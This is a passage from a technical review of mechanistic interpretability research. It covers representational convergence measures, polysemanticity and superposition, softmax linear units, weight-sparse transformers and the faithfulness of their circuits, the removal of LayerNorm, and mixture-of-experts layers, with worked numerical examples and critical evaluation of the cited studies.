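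The correction may be too strict. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying it to the highest score across layers can remove the trend in CKA, so they consider it an open question whether overall structure converges. Such a correction can hide a real match. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.5 with correctly matched inputs and 0.1 with shuffled ones, while another pair scores 0.45 either way. The first pair is clearly related, but the highest matched score is 0.5 and the highest shuffled score is 0.45, so the corrected score is only 0.09. Correcting the first pair alone would give 0.44.

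Part of the disagreement is about what counts as convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and neighbour measures differ both in what they compare and in whether they look at local or overall structure. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify which differences between representations to ignore. If they ignore every linear difference, they face the problem that Kornblith and colleagues identified with wide layers and small samples. If they require all distances to be equal, models with different designs will generally not meet the requirement.

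*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, while acknowledging that researchers disagree about what the models converge to. The results of Ciernik and colleagues suggest a narrower claim. They found that vision models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations on datasets covering a single kind of object, but that many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations on ImageNet-1k.

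Even real similarity between models may come partly from shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between models with random weights. It concludes that training makes these models less alike, and that the remaining similarity comes from their architecture and shared patterns in their data. The scores are consistent with the first conclusion but don't establish the second. Random networks may score high because they largely preserve similarities already present in the input. Training could replace that similarity with a different kind, so we can't tell from the random score how much of the 0.612 is due to architecture. Comparing trained transformers with recurrent models trained on the same text would be a better test.

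## Networks redesigned to be easier to interpret

Developers built most of the networks in these surveys to perform well. Some researchers instead change a network's layers to make what it learns easier to understand. Like the earlier designs, these changes rest on a hypothesis, but the expected gain is in interpretability, which is harder to measure than accuracy or equivariance.

### Superposition

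Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. A common explanation is superposition, in which features overlap because they outnumber the neurons.

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, so the next layer gets the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features are both active, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features seem only half as strong as they are. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together.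 But the first neuron responds to all three features, so its activation alone doesn't show which one is present.

Researchers can try to separate a network's features after training, for example with a sparse autoencoder. Elhage and colleagues suspected that training a network whose features overlap less would be easier. In an ordinary dense network, any neuron can read from every channel, and many neurons can be active at once. If this freedom allows features to overlap, restricting it should separate them. The restriction should also make the network worse at its task, because superposition lets a network store more features.

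### Softmax Linear Units

Elhage and colleagues replaced the nonlinear function in a transformer's feed-forward blocks with the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x).

The largest inputs receive most of the softmax weight and suppress the others, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). A feature that uses one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps nearly its full size, but one spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favour giving each feature its own neuron.

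With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalization layer after SoLU restored normal performance in models with up to 50 billion parameters. The researchers then examined 60 neurons from each of ten models without knowing which design each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it. With 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference that could easily be chance with 60 neurons per model. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs, so SoLU may not be responsible for the whole gain.

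The normalization layer also makes the gain harder to interpret. SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into a vector of length 3.8 and (1, −1, 1, −1) into one of length 0.63, but normalization gives both a length of 2. Later layers therefore receive the spread-out feature at full size, although it looked negligible in the pre-normalization activations that the researchers examined.

Elhage and colleagues found signs that their network regained superposition through the extra normalization layer. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to these words after normalization than before it. The check was informal, and the person sorting knew the hypothesis. But performance also dropped without normalization and recovered with it, which fits the idea that the network needs superposition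 and regained it through this layer.

The interpretability score was based only on a neuron's strongest activations, and SoLU may have moved the confusing features into weaker ones. The score could therefore improve without the whole representation becoming clearer. Elhage and colleagues later added a note calling the measure "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments".

### Training with almost all weights at zero

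In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections between neurons instead. They trained small transformers, most with eight layers, on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept the same share of weights in every matrix and lowered it steadily during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They still computed gradients for every weight, so a zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough to keep.

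A neuron in a network with sparse weights connects to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many channels. Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point. They added a dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store these pairs.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable with ".add" if the variable was defined earlier as a set, or "+=" if it was defined as a string.

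For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning method gives every node an on/off switch and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. Because an on/off switch has no useful gradient, the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. Switching a node off is an activation ablation that fixes the node's activation at its average over the training data.

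Gao and colleagues pruned until the task loss reached 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. At equal loss on ordinary text, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient under this kind of ablation. However, they mainly measured size by counting edges, and a sparse network has fewer edges between any given set of nodes, so part of the difference follows directly from the sparsity constraint.

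### Two circuits in detail

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

- In the first feed-forward block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive output for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
- A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key and the second's as a value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies the value, which raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

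As an invented example, suppose the opening quotation mark is double and has a value of 1 and a score of 8, while the 19 other tokens have values and scores of 0. The softmax then gives the opening mark a weight of 0.994, so the head outputs 0.994. A single mark, with a value of −1, would give −0.994, so the sign of the output depends on whether the opening mark is single or double.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think there are so few connections that researchers could have found the circuit without starting from a task. Some but not all of its nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data.

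Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. Another head uses this average as its query. The additional learned term in its softmax, which lets attention weights add up to less than one, acts as a threshold, so the head becomes active only when the average is high enough to suggest a nested list.

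An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, and one averages 0.1, so a threshold can separate them. But two among 50 tokens average only 0.04. A model that uses this circuit should therefore close long nested lists with too few brackets, and the complete, unpruned model did. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list also caused the model to close the list with two brackets.

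Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, but possibly for a different reason, so this doesn't prove that they average brackets in the same way. Still, the circuit led to a correct prediction of new behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a plausible description of known behaviour. This circuit took more work to explain than the one for strings. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

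### Costs, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, in both training and use. This is because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

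They also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with small networks called bridges that translate between the two models' activations before each block. Part of the training objective is to preserve the dense model's predictions when a run switches from one model to the other partway through.

In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply, even though the string had opened with a double one. In another test, they changed a channel that helps distinguish "while True" from "return True", and the dense model's probability of a colon rose less steeply. They chose both channels by hand, so the results show that changes can be translated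 this way, but not how often it works.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit can perform a task without showing how the full network does it. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories, this time measuring circuit size in nodes. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

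Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of predicting "he" or "she". There was no reason to expect the original model to contain a circuit for the nonsense task, so choosing which nodes to switch off can evidently create new behaviour as well as isolate existing behaviour.

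Other circuits differed from the original in more specific ways. In one, an attention head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token. In another, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names after pruning.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". If the two names always have different genders, a model can choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Drori pruned on such sentences 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender. The original model got 81% of those cases right, so it can't have relied on taking the opposite of the second name's gender.

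Normalization explains some of the problem. Pruning shrinks the final activations, and the last normalization layer enlarges them again, so a few remaining nodes can have an effect that originally required many nodes. Holding the normalization at its original scale made the circuits larger. It improved their answers for same-gender names in one model but worsened them in another.

Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism is of the pruning method and may not apply to sparse training. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is better supported than most because they tested its predictions on the unpruned model. The 16-fold difference lacks this support because it is an average over pruned circuits whose faithfulness they checked only by ablation.

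### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examine one weight at a time instead of pruning. They set each weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

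To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, that recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, here 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. The robust rate in the table includes only weights that reliably pass across ten new samples of text.

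| Model | Passed on one new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the robust rate, measured as a share of nonzero weights, from 1.5% to 9.6%. But the dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights, so it may contain more interpretable weights in total, along with far more that have no known explanation.

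Most weights in the sparse models also failed the test. Some may have a clear role that a short rule about nearby tokens can't express. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The results can still reveal detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seemed to detect numbers in general, but its nine input weights mattered for different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits.

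### Removing LayerNorm

LayerNorm, the normalization layer in many transformers, makes it hard to measure each component's contribution to the output. It divides by the standard deviation of the whole residual stream, so each component's effect depends on all the others. Suppose the components' contributions in favour of a word add up to 20 before normalization, one attention head supplies 6 of this, and the standard deviation is 10 with the head and 8 without it. Removing the head changes the normalized total from 20/10 = 2 to 14/8 = 1.75, a direct effect of 0.25. A common shortcut, direct logit attribution, keeps the standard deviation at 10 and gives an effect of 6/10 = 0.6.

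Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed the LayerNorm layers from the smallest GPT-2 model by training it on another 500 million tokens. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four GPT-2 sizes. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and let the model adapt after each change. The table gives the loss on web text for models given the same number of extra training steps.

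| Model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 |

In the original GPT-2 Small, the shortcut's average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. Without LayerNorm the error was zero, which follows from the algebra. But removing LayerNorm did not improve the accuracy of attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation. Researchers had often blamed LayerNorm for attribution patching's errors, so this result suggests that other nonlinear parts of the network contribute more to those errors.

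Models with LayerNorm removed also differ from the ones they are meant to explain. The first token's vector no longer grew unusually large in GPT-2 Medium, and the share of heads with an attention sink fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. The models also became overconfident. GPT-2 Medium has neurons that adjust its confidence through the final LayerNorm, but these stopped having any effect. On more varied text, GPT-2 XL's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130 because of extreme errors on a few sequences, though its median loss barely changed. So removing LayerNorm simplifies one calculation exactly, but an explanation of the new model may leave out mechanisms in the original.

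### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many recent language models restrict which neurons are active, mainly to save computation. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. This routing might reduce superposition, because features that use different experts can't interfere unless the router chooses those experts together.

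Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in toy networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and rebuild it. A dense network with 100 features and 20 dimensions stored the most features per dimension. Splitting the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 and 20 experts lowered this number towards one. The dense network rebuilt the features more accurately, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This fits the prediction that reducing superposition makes a network less accurate.

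Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or features of computer code, using 1 to 64 neurons. Single neurons detected most concepts well in experts but often didn't in dense models. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. For example, it was larger in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of them, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter.

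But the comparison favours experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that its router had sent there, so the tokens were already partly sorted. They also reported the best result from any layer and any expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, which gives 6,144 experts to search, while a dense model has only one feed-forward block per layer. It would be fairer to divide a dense model's neurons into random groups and give both designs the same number of attempts.

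Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders with about a million latents on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each latent. In each layer, between 57% and 62% of latents had exactly one expert that typically supplied at least a fifth of the contribution. One expert specialised in Java and Android code and another in web page code.

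Superposition can persist even when experts specialise by subject. In the middle of the three layers, an average expert was a main contributor to about 9,000 latents, so it still handles many features. The exact number depends on the autoencoder's size, and its latents may not be the features the model uses. Mixture-of-experts layers probably make it easier to find where a model handles a subject, but there is weaker evidence that they make individual neurons easier to interpret.

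### Redesign or existing models

The main argument for redesign is that researchers can read an explanation from the network's own weights. Many tools for existing models instead train a second network to imitate part of the model, and the second network can compute its outputs differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a toy model with known circuits, where one such tool could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers.

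The main argument against redesign is that researchers end up explaining a different network from the ones people use. Ordinary networks may also be easier to interpret than the case for redesign assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in ordinary feed-forward blocks describe a model's computation as sparsely as the latents of sparse autoencoders do. They could therefore trace circuits through the neurons without training a second network. A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to understand if each neuron has several meanings.

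Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse training to produce the most capable models. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that having to train a new model is a downside, which the team accepts to get clean circuits. They hope to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, learn which mechanisms recur in them, and look for those mechanisms in larger dense models.

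That plan works only if sparse and dense networks solve problems in similar ways. Gao and colleagues found that the two kinds of model have trouble with largely the same tokens, overlapping about as much as dense models trained from different random seeds. Different mechanisms could still produce the same errors. Researchers can use bridges to test the similarity more directly, by changing a feature in the sparse model and predicting what the dense model will do. To find out how often the explanations transfer, they would need to choose the tasks and channels in advance and report both failures and successes.
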